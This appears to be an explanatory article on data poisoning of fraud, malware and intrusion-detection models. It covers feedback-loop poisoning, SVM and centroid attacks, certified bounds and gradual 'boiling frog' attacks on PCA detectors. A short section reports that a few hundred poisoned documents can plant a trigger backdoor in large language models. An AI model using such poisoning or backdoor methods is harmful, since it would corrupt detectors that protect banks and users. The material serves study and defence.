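# Training-data security for fraud, malware and intrusion detection models

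## How security classifiers learn and where their training data comes from

Banks, security vendors and network operators handle far more payments, files and connections than people can inspect, so they use machine-learning models to pick out the ones to block. These models learn from records of past activity, so the criminals they are meant to stop produce some of their training data. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Successful poisoning can teach a fraud detector, malware scanner or intrusion detector to let later attacks through.

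According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first poisoning attacks were on security tools. Researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Later attacks targeted malware classifiers, detectors of malicious PDF files and network traffic monitors.

### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and their errors

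A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as fraudulent or legitimate. It learns from training examples, each with a label, which is the answer recorded for that example. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, often without labels. Both use features, the numbers and categories that describe an event, such as a payment amount or the traffic volume on a network link.

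*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) compares a classifier with an anomaly detector. The classifier, a spam filter called SpamBayes, scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The anomaly detector monitored traffic volumes on the 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network, and was trained without labels. To corrupt the spam filter, an attacker needed messages that would end up with the wrong label, whereas anyone able to add traffic to the network during the training period could directly shift what the detector treated as normal.

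Both kinds of model produce false positives, which are legitimate events flagged as malicious, and false negatives, which are malicious events passed as legitimate. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tie each error to a security goal. False negatives let attackers reach the assets the model protects, while false positives keep legitimate users from their work.

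True attacks are rare, so overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of a detector. Suppose a bank processes a million transfers, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model that passes every transfer is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. A second model catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate transfers. It is the better detector, although it is only about 99.0% accurate and roughly one in twelve of its 10,890 alerts is a real fraud. Overall accuracy also hides the effects of poisoning. If corrupted training data made the second model miss 20 more frauds, its accuracy would fall by only 0.002 percentage points. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), an account of a working card-fraud system, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues recommend instead counting the frauds among the few transactions that investigators have time to check.

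### A bank transfer from event to retraining

Suppose a criminal with stolen credentials logs in to a customer's online banking and sends 400 euros abroad. The bank records a few raw fields about the transfer. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) analyses Italian bank data in which these fields include the amount, the time, the customer, the recipient's account and the IP address of the connection. The bank's system then computes aggregated features from the customer's history, such as average weekly spending or the number of transactions per day. A 400-euro transfer that looks ordinary by itself may be unusual for this customer.

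Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe the remaining steps for card payments, and a transfer goes through much the same ones. Fixed rules block requests that are clearly fraudulent. For the rest, the model uses the features to estimate the probability of fraud, and the riskiest transactions become alerts. Investigators call the customer and record the transaction as genuine or fraudulent. In this card system, the model scores payments that the issuer has already authorised, so an alert mainly helps to block the card before the next fraud.

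Transaction labels come from three sources. Investigators' verdicts arrive first but cover only a small fraction of each day's transactions. Customers' disputes arrive later, because people check their statements at different intervals and the paperwork takes time. If a transaction has been neither investigated nor disputed after a set number of days, the system labels it genuine by default and adds it to the training set.

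In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' formal description, a classifier trained on data up to day *t* − 1 ranks the transactions of day *t* by risk, and investigators check the *k* riskiest. Their verdicts also cover the other recent transactions on the same cards. After a further δ days, every transaction from day *t* is labelled "genuine" unless an investigator or a customer has identified it as fraud. A fraud therefore enters the training set labelled as genuine if it ranks below the first *k*, investigators do not check its card, and no customer disputes it within δ days.

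In this feedback loop, the bank labels a missed fraud as genuine and later trains its model on that label, so the attacker never has to alter a label directly. Retraining means updating a deployed model on newly collected data, and the card system does it once a day. Each round can move the boundary between fraudulent and genuine transactions a little further in the attacker's favour, an effect that Paladini and colleagues use to poison models of bank fraud.

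Customers can break the loop by reporting fraud that the system missed. Someone who notices the missing 400 euros will complain, and the transfer then gets the label "fraud". Paladini and colleagues leave this out of their threat model. They assume that a victim gains protection only when the detection system flags a transfer, which is an assumption that favours the attacker. At a real bank, the strength of the loop depends on how many missed frauds customers report before the default label applies.

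Fraud detection often has to be quick. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real detection system whose operator had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts made at least one further transaction within the first day. In online retail, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), manual reviewers decide within minutes or hours, but chargebacks, the payment reversals that follow a cardholder's complaint, often arrive late. A bank that waits longer before labelling transactions legitimate by default will mislabel fewer frauds, but it will also train on older data, which is a problem because of concept drift, the change over time in what normal or malicious activity looks like.

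The missing labels distort the bank's estimates of model performance as well as its training. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate from the available labels is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to either the model's decision or the true label, but biased if the model's decision determines which labels arrive. Fraud detection is largely the second case, because investigators look mostly at transactions the model flagged and their verdicts reveal little about those it let through. Payment companies respond partly by waiting. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common when they evaluate fraud models, which is long enough for a model that retrains daily to go through 120 updates.

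### A suspicious file

Security software handles a program that arrives as an email attachment in a similar way. It extracts features from the program, such as the system functions it calls, and a model scores the file. The software then quarantines the file or lets it run, and the vendor may keep a copy for training. There is no account holder to ask whether the file is malicious, so the label has to come from another source. Barreno and colleagues mention two possibilities, manual classification and observation of what an input does to a test system. For the second, a vendor can run the file on an isolated machine and record its behaviour. Malware that stays inactive during the test may enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the next version of the model will learn from it as a legitimate program.

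A file has an advantage over a payment as a training example because it does not change. If analysts later discover what the program does, the vendor can correct the stored label and retrain the model, provided it still knows which examples it used.

### Where corrupted data can enter

Some routes into the training data let an attacker choose features, some let them choose labels, and a few let them choose both.

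| Entry point | Control of features | Control of labels |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own payments, files or traffic | Partial | None directly; a missed attack may get the label "legitimate" by default |
| User reports | Only if the attacker also created the reported item | Yes, where the operator trusts the report |
| Analysts' verdicts | None | Indirect, by deceiving the analyst |
| Shared malware feeds | Yes, for the files that the attacker submits | Usually none |
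| Public datasets | Yes, for the examples that the attacker contributes or alters | Only if the attacker can edit the labels too |
| Outsourced labelling | None | Yes |
| Insiders | Yes, with write access | Yes, with write access |

Any attacker can influence the training data through their own activity, but this gives them limited control. A fraudster chooses the amount and time of a transfer, but the bank computes the aggregated features from a history that the fraudster did not create. A spammer chooses every word of a message but cannot control the information that mail servers add in transit. In the Abilene study, Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add traffic to the network but could not delay or remove anyone else's.

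The reliability of user-reported labels depends on who the users are. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick a mailbox owner into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to get a strange-looking harmless message marked as spam. They therefore set aside attacks that needed spam labeled "legitimate". They add that the situation changes with webmail services, where many account holders may be malicious and can mislabel mail on purpose.

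Automatic labelling can let an attacker control both the training data and its labels. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote rules to block worms. Autograph treated machines that scanned the network as infected and derived its rules from their traffic. An attacker's machine could therefore scan the network to be labelled infected, then send traffic that resembled a legitimate service's, causing Autograph to write rules that blocked the service.

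Third-party data pose another difficulty because the operator did not observe the events. Security companies exchange malware samples through shared feeds, where outsiders can supply files that somebody else labels. This makes the feeds a natural route for clean-label attacks. Public datasets matter more for malware and network models than for bank fraud models, because banks rarely publish their data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who prepare data for language models, though it notes that the feasibility of this is less well studied. The same concern applies to any firm that outsources its labelling.

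Insiders can tamper with the widest range of training data. An outsider normally produces only malicious examples, but an employee with write access could also alter the legitimate ones, a threat that Huang and colleagues leave to future work. To tell later how a bad example entered the data, a bank or vendor needs provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it.

### Evasion and the types of poisoning

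Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits the trained model's mistakes without changing the model. The second is the attacker's goal, which is either to cause false negatives (an integrity attack) or to disrupt the service, usually through false positives (an availability attack). The third is specificity, which runs from a single chosen input to a broad class of inputs. The axes are independent, so they yield eight combinations. Huang and colleagues keep the scheme and add a third goal, violating privacy by extracting confidential information from a model.

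Evasion means disguising an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. In this scheme, evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity, while poisoning is causative. But Paladini and colleagues point out that a fraudulent transfer that evades a bank's current fraud detection model also poisons the next one if the bank trains on it as legitimate.

Poisoning takes several forms, which differ in what they do to the model and in what the attacker must control:

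- An availability attack makes a model worse in general, for example by causing floods of false alarms.
- Targeted poisoning makes a model fail on chosen cases while it works normally on the rest.
- A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's answer when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern of feature values. According to NIST, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control at both ends, since the attacker must place the pattern in the training data and again in the later input.
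- In clean-label poisoning the attacker adds or alters examples but does not control their labels. This is a restriction on the attacker's means, so a backdoor can also be clean-label.

The term "clean-label" can mislead, because the label may be false. If a bank misses a fraud and labels it legitimate in its training set, the attack still counts as clean-label in this sense because the bank, not the attacker, chose the label.

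The poisoning rate measures the size of an attack as the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. The attack success rate measures its effect as the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. The poisoning rate works well when attackers insert whole examples, such as spam messages. It works poorly for network traffic, where an attacker may add a little to every time interval, so Huang and colleagues measure the volume of added traffic instead. To detect the damage, an operator needs a trusted test set of examples with verified labels, kept out of training and protected from undetected changes. Testing on this set may still miss targeted attacks and backdoors if it contains none of the attacker's chosen inputs and no backdoor trigger.

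Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model, a grey-box attacker knows something, and a black-box attacker knows nothing. An attacker with partial or no knowledge can build a surrogate model that imitates the target and use it to prepare the attack. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker and assume knowledge of the training algorithm. Paladini and colleagues consider full knowledge of a bank's system barely achievable and treat it as the worst case. Both positions are reasonable, but a loss figure from a white-box experiment represents the upper range of losses and should not be used as a forecast.

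### How poisoning hides an attacker

Attackers can poison training data so that the model learns to treat a later attack as harmless. Barreno and colleagues illustrate this with a spammer who sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned advertisement. The filter learns to associate those words with good mail and later lets the advertisement through. For this to work, the filter must retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign starts. If the attack succeeds, the detector raises no alarm, so staff have no particular reason to investigate.

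The other way is to produce so many false alarms that people stop relying on the detector. Huang and colleagues expect that a user whose spam filter hides many legitimate messages will probably disable it and then see the spam as well. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that fraud investigators might ignore further alerts when too many prove false. False alarms can also hide fraud from investigators who still trust the detector. If a team can check *k* alerts a day and legitimate transactions fill the top *k* places, the team misses the real frauds ranked below them, even though the model still gives those frauds high scores.

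The evidence for the two routes is uneven. Experimenters can directly measure how many malicious inputs a poisoned model passes, or how many legitimate ones it flags. But neither of these papers tests the expectation that working staff would respond to the false alarms by switching the detector off. An attack by false alarms is also easy to notice. Barreno and colleagues observe that users who detect a failure may abandon the system, but that the risks can be greater when they do not detect it.

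### Differences from language models

Large language models can acquire backdoors too. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text.

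Attackers routinely generate part of the data that fraud, malware and intrusion models learn from. Someone who wants to poison a language model has to place documents where a developer will collect them, while a fraudster's successful payments enter the bank's records automatically. Security models are also retrained often. The card system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrains daily, and the network detector of Huang and colleagues retrains weekly. Each round gives the attacker another attempt, and Huang and colleagues note that coordination over many rounds can turn a weak attack into a strong one. They also list retraining as a possible defence, because it makes it harder for an attacker to learn about a detector and adapt to it.

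Payment records are tables whose fields have fixed meanings, and many of the fields depend on one another. The features of programs and network traffic have similar constraints. An attacker writing text for a language model can combine almost any words, but changing one field of a payment or network connection may produce a record that could not exist. NIST reports that methods developed for images often fail on security data for this reason.

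A fraud classifier depends on labels that arrive days or months after the event, whereas a language model's basic training on raw text needs no separate labels. The delay hampers both defenders and attackers. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a criminal who has a limited number of stolen cards. A payment that goes through does not prove that the model accepted it, because an investigator may still block the card, and each card's history changes how the system treats the next attempt. A criminal with unlimited cards could use each one once and learn quickly, but with only a few cards the learning is slow, and concept drift may have changed the model before it is complete.

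## What theory says a small share of corrupted data can do

An attacker who adds records to a training set influences the model only indirectly, because the training algorithm fits the model to all the data, most of which may be uncorrupted. Theorists work out how much damage a few records can do by treating poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's problem

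The attacker chooses a set of poisoned records, *P*, to maximise

*L*(θ̂; *V*), where θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *P*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | The clean training data | Honest transfers and correctly labelled frauds |
| *P* | The records that the attacker adds, up to some limit | Transfers that the attacker makes |
| *D* ∪ *P* | Everything the model learns from | The bank's full training set |
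| θ | The adjustable numbers inside the model | The weight that the model gives to the amount or the recipient |
| *L*(θ; *S*) | The loss, a penalty for the errors that a model with parameters θ makes on a set of examples *S* | High if the model passes frauds or blocks honest transfers |
| θ̂ | The parameters that training selects | The fraud model after retraining |
| *V* | The examples on which the attacker wants errors | Next month's transfers, or one planned fraud |

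The inner minimisation problem is ordinary training. The defender solves it without knowing which records are poisoned, and the attacker chooses *P* by anticipating the result.

The choice of *V* determines the type of attack. In an availability attack, *V* is a sample of ordinary activity, so a high loss means errors of every kind. In targeted poisoning, *V* contains only the attacker's planned frauds, correctly labeled as fraud, and a high loss means the model classifies them as legitimate. In a backdoor attack, *V* contains inputs that carry the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must also keep the loss on ordinary activity low.

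The problem is hard because each candidate set *P* produces a different model, so the attacker has to work out the result of training before judging the candidate. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the exact problem intractable in general. Some researchers search for damaging records, and the harm those records cause is a lower bound on what an attacker can do. Others prove upper bounds on the harm that any attacker of a given kind can do.

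### One poisoned record against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, took the first approach. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary that has a wide margin on either side. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary lies, so one badly placed record can have a large influence.

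In their version of the problem, the attacker adds a single record *p* with a label fixed in advance, and chooses its features to maximise

*L*(*p*) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ)).

The sum runs over a validation set, a sample that the attacker uses to measure the damage. Each xₖ is the features of one validation example, and yₖ is its true class, +1 or −1. The function fₚ is the SVM trained on the clean data plus *p*. It gives each example a score, whose sign is the predicted class.

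The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. For an example of class +1, a score of 1.5 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.4 gives 0.6 and a score of −2 gives 3.

The inner problem enters this formula through fₚ, because moving *p* changes the trained SVM. Biggio and colleagues showed how to predict that change for a small move, as long as the same examples continue to determine the boundary. Their method moves *p* in small steps to increase the loss and updates the SVM after each one. The loss has many local peaks, and the search may stop at one that is not the highest, so the damage they measured is a lower limit on what a single record can do.

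They tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, training one SVM on 100 images for each of three pairs (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0). In the runs they present as examples, a single poisoned image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for each poisoned image began with an ordinary image carrying the wrong label. The final image did far more damage than the starting one, so random labelling mistakes are a poor guide to what a deliberate attack can do. As they added more poisoned images, the average error rose steadily, although results varied widely between runs because the training sets were so small.

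A bank or security vendor trains on far more than 100 examples, and three further assumptions favour the attacker:

- The attacker knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but point out that an attacker could use similar data from the same source instead.
- The attacker chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation, since someone who sends a message to a spam filter cannot decide how its users will mark it. Default labelling at a bank gives a fraudster only one of the two labels, "genuine".
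- The attacker can produce a real object with the chosen features. This is easy for an image, whose features are its pixels. It is much harder for an email or a program, where the attacker has to find a working example that yields the right numbers.

The experiments also depended on how far the researchers let the poisoned record move from the rest of the data. They capped this distance because, with the simplest kind of SVM, the loss can keep rising as the distance grows. A defender can impose a similar cap by removing extreme records before training.

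### Moving the mean of an anomaly detector

For a simpler model, the best attack can be calculated exactly. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that stores the mean of its training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius of that mean. Several intrusion detection systems have used this method. The detector learns online, meaning it updates the mean after each point it accepts.

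The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside the radius, such as a request that exploits a flaw in a web server. The attacker places each poisoned point just inside the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. The detector classifies the point as normal and includes it in the mean, which moves slightly towards the target. Kloft and Laskov proved that no other placement moves this detector's mean faster. They measure the attacker's progress by the shift *D*, which is the distance the mean has moved towards the target divided by the radius.

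Suppose the detector accepts points within distance 1 of the mean of 100 points, and the attacker wants it to accept a point at distance 3. The mean has to move by 2.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new point moves the mean slightly less than the one before. Starting from 100 points, the first poisoned point moves it by 1/101, the second by 1/102, and so on. If the detector starts with *n* points, *i* poisoned points shift the mean by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points to shift it by a distance *D*. For *n* = 100 and *D* = 2, this bound is about 639, and adding up the individual steps gives 643. The number of points needed grows exponentially with *D*, so a shift of 3 would take about 1,900.

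A detector that never discounts old data adapts poorly to concept drift, so operators often let the influence of old data fade. Suppose each update now moves the mean by 1/100 of the gap between the mean and the new point. Every poisoned point lies at distance 1 from the current mean, so it moves the mean by 0.01. The shift after *i* points is *i*/*n*, with *n* = 100. The attacker therefore needs 200 points for a shift of 2 and only 300 for a shift of 3.

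In both cases, the original 100 points end up with about 13% of the weight in the mean. The attacker has to outweigh the legitimate data either way, but needs far fewer points when the detector forgets old data.

Kloft and Laskov also considered other rules for choosing which stored point to drop. Dropping the oldest point or a random one lets the attacker make essentially the same steady progress. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one preserves the variety of the data, but in their simulations the mean still moved at a constant rate, and with many features it moved faster than *i*/*n*.

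### When honest data pull the mean back

The analysis so far assumes that only the attacker sends data. On a working network, honest traffic also arrives and pulls the mean back towards its old position. Kloft and Laskov model this mix with ν, the probability that the next update comes from the attacker.

An attacker's point moves the mean forward by 1/*n*, measured in radii. An honest point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average, where *D* is the current shift. If a share ν of the points comes from the attacker, the two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected shift settles at ν/(1 − ν).

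With 5% of the updates, the attacker can expect to move the mean by only about 0.05, however long the attack lasts. Chance also moves the mean. For a detector with *n* = 100, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.075, which is larger than the expected shift but far below 2. The attacker needs more than two thirds of the updates to reach an expected shift of 2, because at exactly two thirds the expected shift approaches 2 without reaching it. With three quarters, the expected shift reaches 2 after about 440 updates, about 330 of them the attacker's.

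These results assume that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius stays fixed, as Kloft and Laskov (2012) state in the journal version of the paper. They consider a fixed radius realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and they warn that a detector that learned its own radius would give attackers something else to poison. The results also assume that the attacker knows the detector's state at all times and can add data but cannot alter or delete any, and that the average of the honest points stays the same, so there is no concept drift.

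The formula ν/(1 − ν) also requires the detector to use every honest point, however far the mean has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. It cannot hold in the example, because all the honest points lie within distance 1 of the original mean, and almost all of them are outside the accepted region once the mean has moved by 2. A detector that learns only from points it accepts would have started discarding honest points long before then, beginning with those that pulled the mean back most.

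A simple case, not taken from their paper, illustrates the difference. Suppose the honest points are spread evenly along a line between −1 and 1. When the mean has moved by *D*, the detector rejects a fraction *D*/2 of them, and the average pull from the rest is proportional to *D*(2 − *D*)/4 instead of *D*. This pull peaks at a quarter when *D* = 1 and then weakens, so an attacker with more than a fifth of the updates can expect to push the mean to 2. An operator of such a detector who relied on the two-thirds figure would be overconfident. A small share would still have little effect, and 5% of the updates would shift the mean by about 0.11.

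This attack would be hard to miss, because the detector would be flagging half of all honest points by the time it was halfway to the goal. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a defence. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and suspends learning. The expected shift then cannot exceed

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the bound is about 0.058, close to the 0.053 from the simpler formula. The defence works only if the operator can measure false positives reliably before the detector learns from the new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest first holding the data back, for example for 24 hours.

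The researchers tested the theory on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, compared with 2 in the example above, so the attacker needed a much smaller share of the traffic. The formula gave minimum shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This supports the formula well under the conditions it assumes, but they simulated the full attack with a limited share of the traffic for only one exploit.

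How difficult it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the data depends on whose data the detector averages. Kloft and Laskov expect it to be difficult on a busy website, but a fraudster who takes over a rarely used bank account could easily supply a larger share of that customer's recent history.

### Upper bounds on the damage to average performance

The centroid results apply to one kind of detector and one kind of attack. Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold for every possible set of poisoned records. They considered a defender who removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add up to ε*n* records to *n* clean ones. With ε = 0.03, the attacker can add up to three records for every hundred clean ones.

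The argument compares the poisoned model with any other fixed model θ. A loss is never negative, so the poisoned model's loss on the clean data is no larger than its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training chose that model because it had the lowest combined loss, so θ cannot have a lower one. The combined loss of θ, in turn, is at most its loss on the clean data plus the worst loss that the poisoned records could cause. Divided by the number of clean records, the bound is

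*U*(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record that passes the filter).

Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data, and its loss on any record that passes the filter is at most 2. If the attacker adds poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data, the model trained on the combined data will have an average loss on the clean data of at most 0.04 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.10. The defender can search for the model parameters θ that give the lowest bound. The same search produces a candidate attack, and if the loss it causes is close to the bound, the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

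Without a filter, an attacker may be able to add a record with an enormous loss, which would make the bound useless even when ε is very small.

Applying the result for clean training data to future data involves two approximations. It assumes that the training set is large enough for losses on it to resemble losses on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean records the model needs. The method also requires a convex loss, which has no local minima apart from the global one. This generally excludes neural networks, because an attacker might cause their training to stop at a bad solution.

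The strength of the guarantee varied widely between datasets in the experiments. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender a filter that used the true centre of each class, which no real defender would know. They certified an error rate of at most 7% on images of the digits 1 and 7, and at most 10% on a set of dog and fish images, even when the attacker added poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the combined set. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

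Text was much easier to attack than images. On film reviews, adding 3% harmful records raised the error of a classifier that tells positive reviews from negative ones from 12% to 23%, despite the same kind of filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which leave room for harmful records that still look normal. Emails used to train spam filters were also considerably more vulnerable than the images. Security data often have many features too, so the text results are probably more relevant than the image results, although the researchers did not test malware, payments or network traffic.

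The guarantee also weakened when the filter had to learn the class centres from the poisoned data. When the attacker added 30% to the digit images, the estimated centres moved, the filter accepted harmful records and the error rose from 1% to 40%. Like the centroid detector, the filter recognises outliers using a mean that the attacker can move. When the attacker added 5% or less, the researchers could still certify that the digit and animal classifiers were resilient.

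A bank could use such bounds to compare defences before deployment, but not to certify the model it runs, because calculating them requires the clean data. A bank that could identify its clean data would not need the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues say they designed the method for use before deployment.

They also assume the attacker acts only once, before training, whereas fraudsters can watch how a bank responds and adjust their next transfers. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that most certificates share this limitation and that attackers who react during learning can do significantly more damage. It develops bounds for such attackers and demonstrates them on two basic problems, estimating a mean and sorting examples into two classes.

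### Why an average can hide one bad case

A bound on average loss limits the total damage but does not protect any particular case. Because frauds are so rare, a bank's model could miss every one of them and still satisfy a guarantee of at most 7% error. Even a much stricter guarantee could allow a single planned fraud. Steinhardt and colleagues bound only the damage to overall performance and do not address targeted attacks.

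A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger is present, and it can leave overall performance unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned record can be enough to create a backdoor that works with high probability. The results cover linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features, and a common type of neural network. Earlier proofs required the attacker either to poison many records or to know the clean data exactly. In this paper's proofs, the attacker needs only general facts, such as the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training method.

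For linear models, the proof gives a stronger result if the clean data do not vary in the direction of the poisoned record. This could happen if the record used a combination of feature values that never occurs in honest data. The poisoned and clean models then give identical answers on every clean input, so testing on clean data cannot tell them apart, however large the trusted test set. In less extreme cases their average performance differs, but the bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the training set grows.

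The proof does not show that one record could corrupt a working fraud detector. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch the poisoned record, and their guarantee requires a record whose size can grow with the training set, which could make it stand out. Smaller records were enough in their experiments, which included spam and phishing datasets. As with any backdoor, the attacker would also have to control the training record and the later input, including any trigger fields that the bank computes itself.

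To protect one particular transfer, a defender needs a guarantee about the model's prediction for that transfer rather than about its predictions on average. Some methods that take a vote among separately trained models aim to provide this.

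## Experiments on detectors that learn normal behaviour

The bounds for centroid detectors apply to a model that stores one mean and one radius. Most anomaly detectors for networks, computers and industrial plants instead learn correlations among many measurements, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how easily an attacker can corrupt them. Experiments on Abilene, a US backbone network, produced the standard example of gradual poisoning and an early defence against it.

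### How principal component analysis separates normal traffic from the rest

The Abilene network had 12 access points, and the traffic from one access point to another is called a flow. The network's monitoring recorded the total volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, but did not measure the 144 flows directly. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, adds traffic to every link on its route, but each link carries so many flows that the increase can be hard to see.

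In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed detecting such floods with principal component analysis (PCA). The method treats each five-minute measurement as a point with 54 coordinates. Many links get busier and quieter together, so the points spread mainly along a few directions. PCA finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variance. The detector splits each new measurement into a part along these four directions, which it treats as normal, and a remainder. It raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

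Suppose a simpler detector keeps only one direction, and a flood shifts the measurement by 10 units. If the shift is at an angle φ to the learned direction, the remainder is 10 × sin φ, which is 10 units at 90 degrees and 5 units at 30 degrees. With an alarm threshold of 6, the detector would catch the flood at 90 degrees but miss it at 30.

Poisoning reduces the angle between the target flow and the directions PCA learns. The attacker first adds varying amounts of junk traffic to the flow that will later carry the flood, which increases the variance along that flow. Because PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, the learned directions turn towards the flow. A constant amount of extra traffic would not have this effect, because PCA subtracts the average first.

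### One week of added traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (*ANTIDOTE*, 2009) used traffic recorded in 2004 to measure the effect of poisoning. They trained the detector on one week of poisoned data, then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in every five-minute interval of the following week, or about 290,000 floods. They chose the two weeks on which the unpoisoned detector performed best.

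The attacker controlled a point where traffic entered the network and could only add traffic. In the more realistic version, the attacker saw only the volume on that link and added the most traffic when the link was already busy. To find the limits of the method, the researchers also tested an attacker they considered unrealistic, who knew the present and future volumes on every link and could add traffic anywhere. Even this attacker did best by adding traffic only along the flow that would carry the flood.

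| Attacker's knowledge | Average increase in traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.67% |
| Own link only | 10% | 28% |
| Whole network | 10% | 38% |
| Whole network | 30% | About 90% |

At a miss rate of 28%, the attacker is still more likely to fail than succeed on any one attempt, although Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker could try again. With 20% added traffic, the detector also did little better than guessing at separating floods from normal traffic, whatever threshold was used.

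In an earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues achieved a smaller effect with less traffic, doubling the miss rate with only 4% more traffic on the affected links. They also found that keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

These percentages are shares of a whole link's traffic. A link carries many flows, so 10% of its traffic may be a much larger share of the flow the attacker is poisoning. An operator who could measure individual flows might notice the change more easily.

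### The "boiling frog" attack

A "boiling frog" attack spreads the poisoning over several of the detector's weekly retrainings. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly.

Each week, the operator discards the intervals that the current detector flags and trains the next detector on the rest. The attacker starts with a small amount of extra traffic, most of which passes. The next detector, trained on that traffic, allows slightly more, so the attacker can add more the following week. A bank that trains on missed frauds labelled as genuine creates a similar loop.

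When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took longer to have the same effect.

Discarding flagged intervals gave little protection. At growth rates of up to 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. At 15% it rejected much more at first, but after a month enough had got through to lower the rejection rate to about 5%.

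An attacker with only one week would have needed to add about 18% to the traffic to reach a miss rate of 50%. In the gradual attack, growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, which is only slightly less, although Rubinstein and colleagues describe the attack as using far less added traffic. Its clearer advantage is that the traffic never jumps by more than 5% from one week to the next.

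The researchers ran the gradual attack on artificial traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that even the unpoisoned detector did not work consistently from week to week. They generated weeks that all followed the same daily cycles, with random noise and occasional anomalies. They argue that this was an easy case for the detector, because genuine drift makes poisoning harder to recognise. But drift might also hinder the attacker by turning the learned directions away from the chosen flow.

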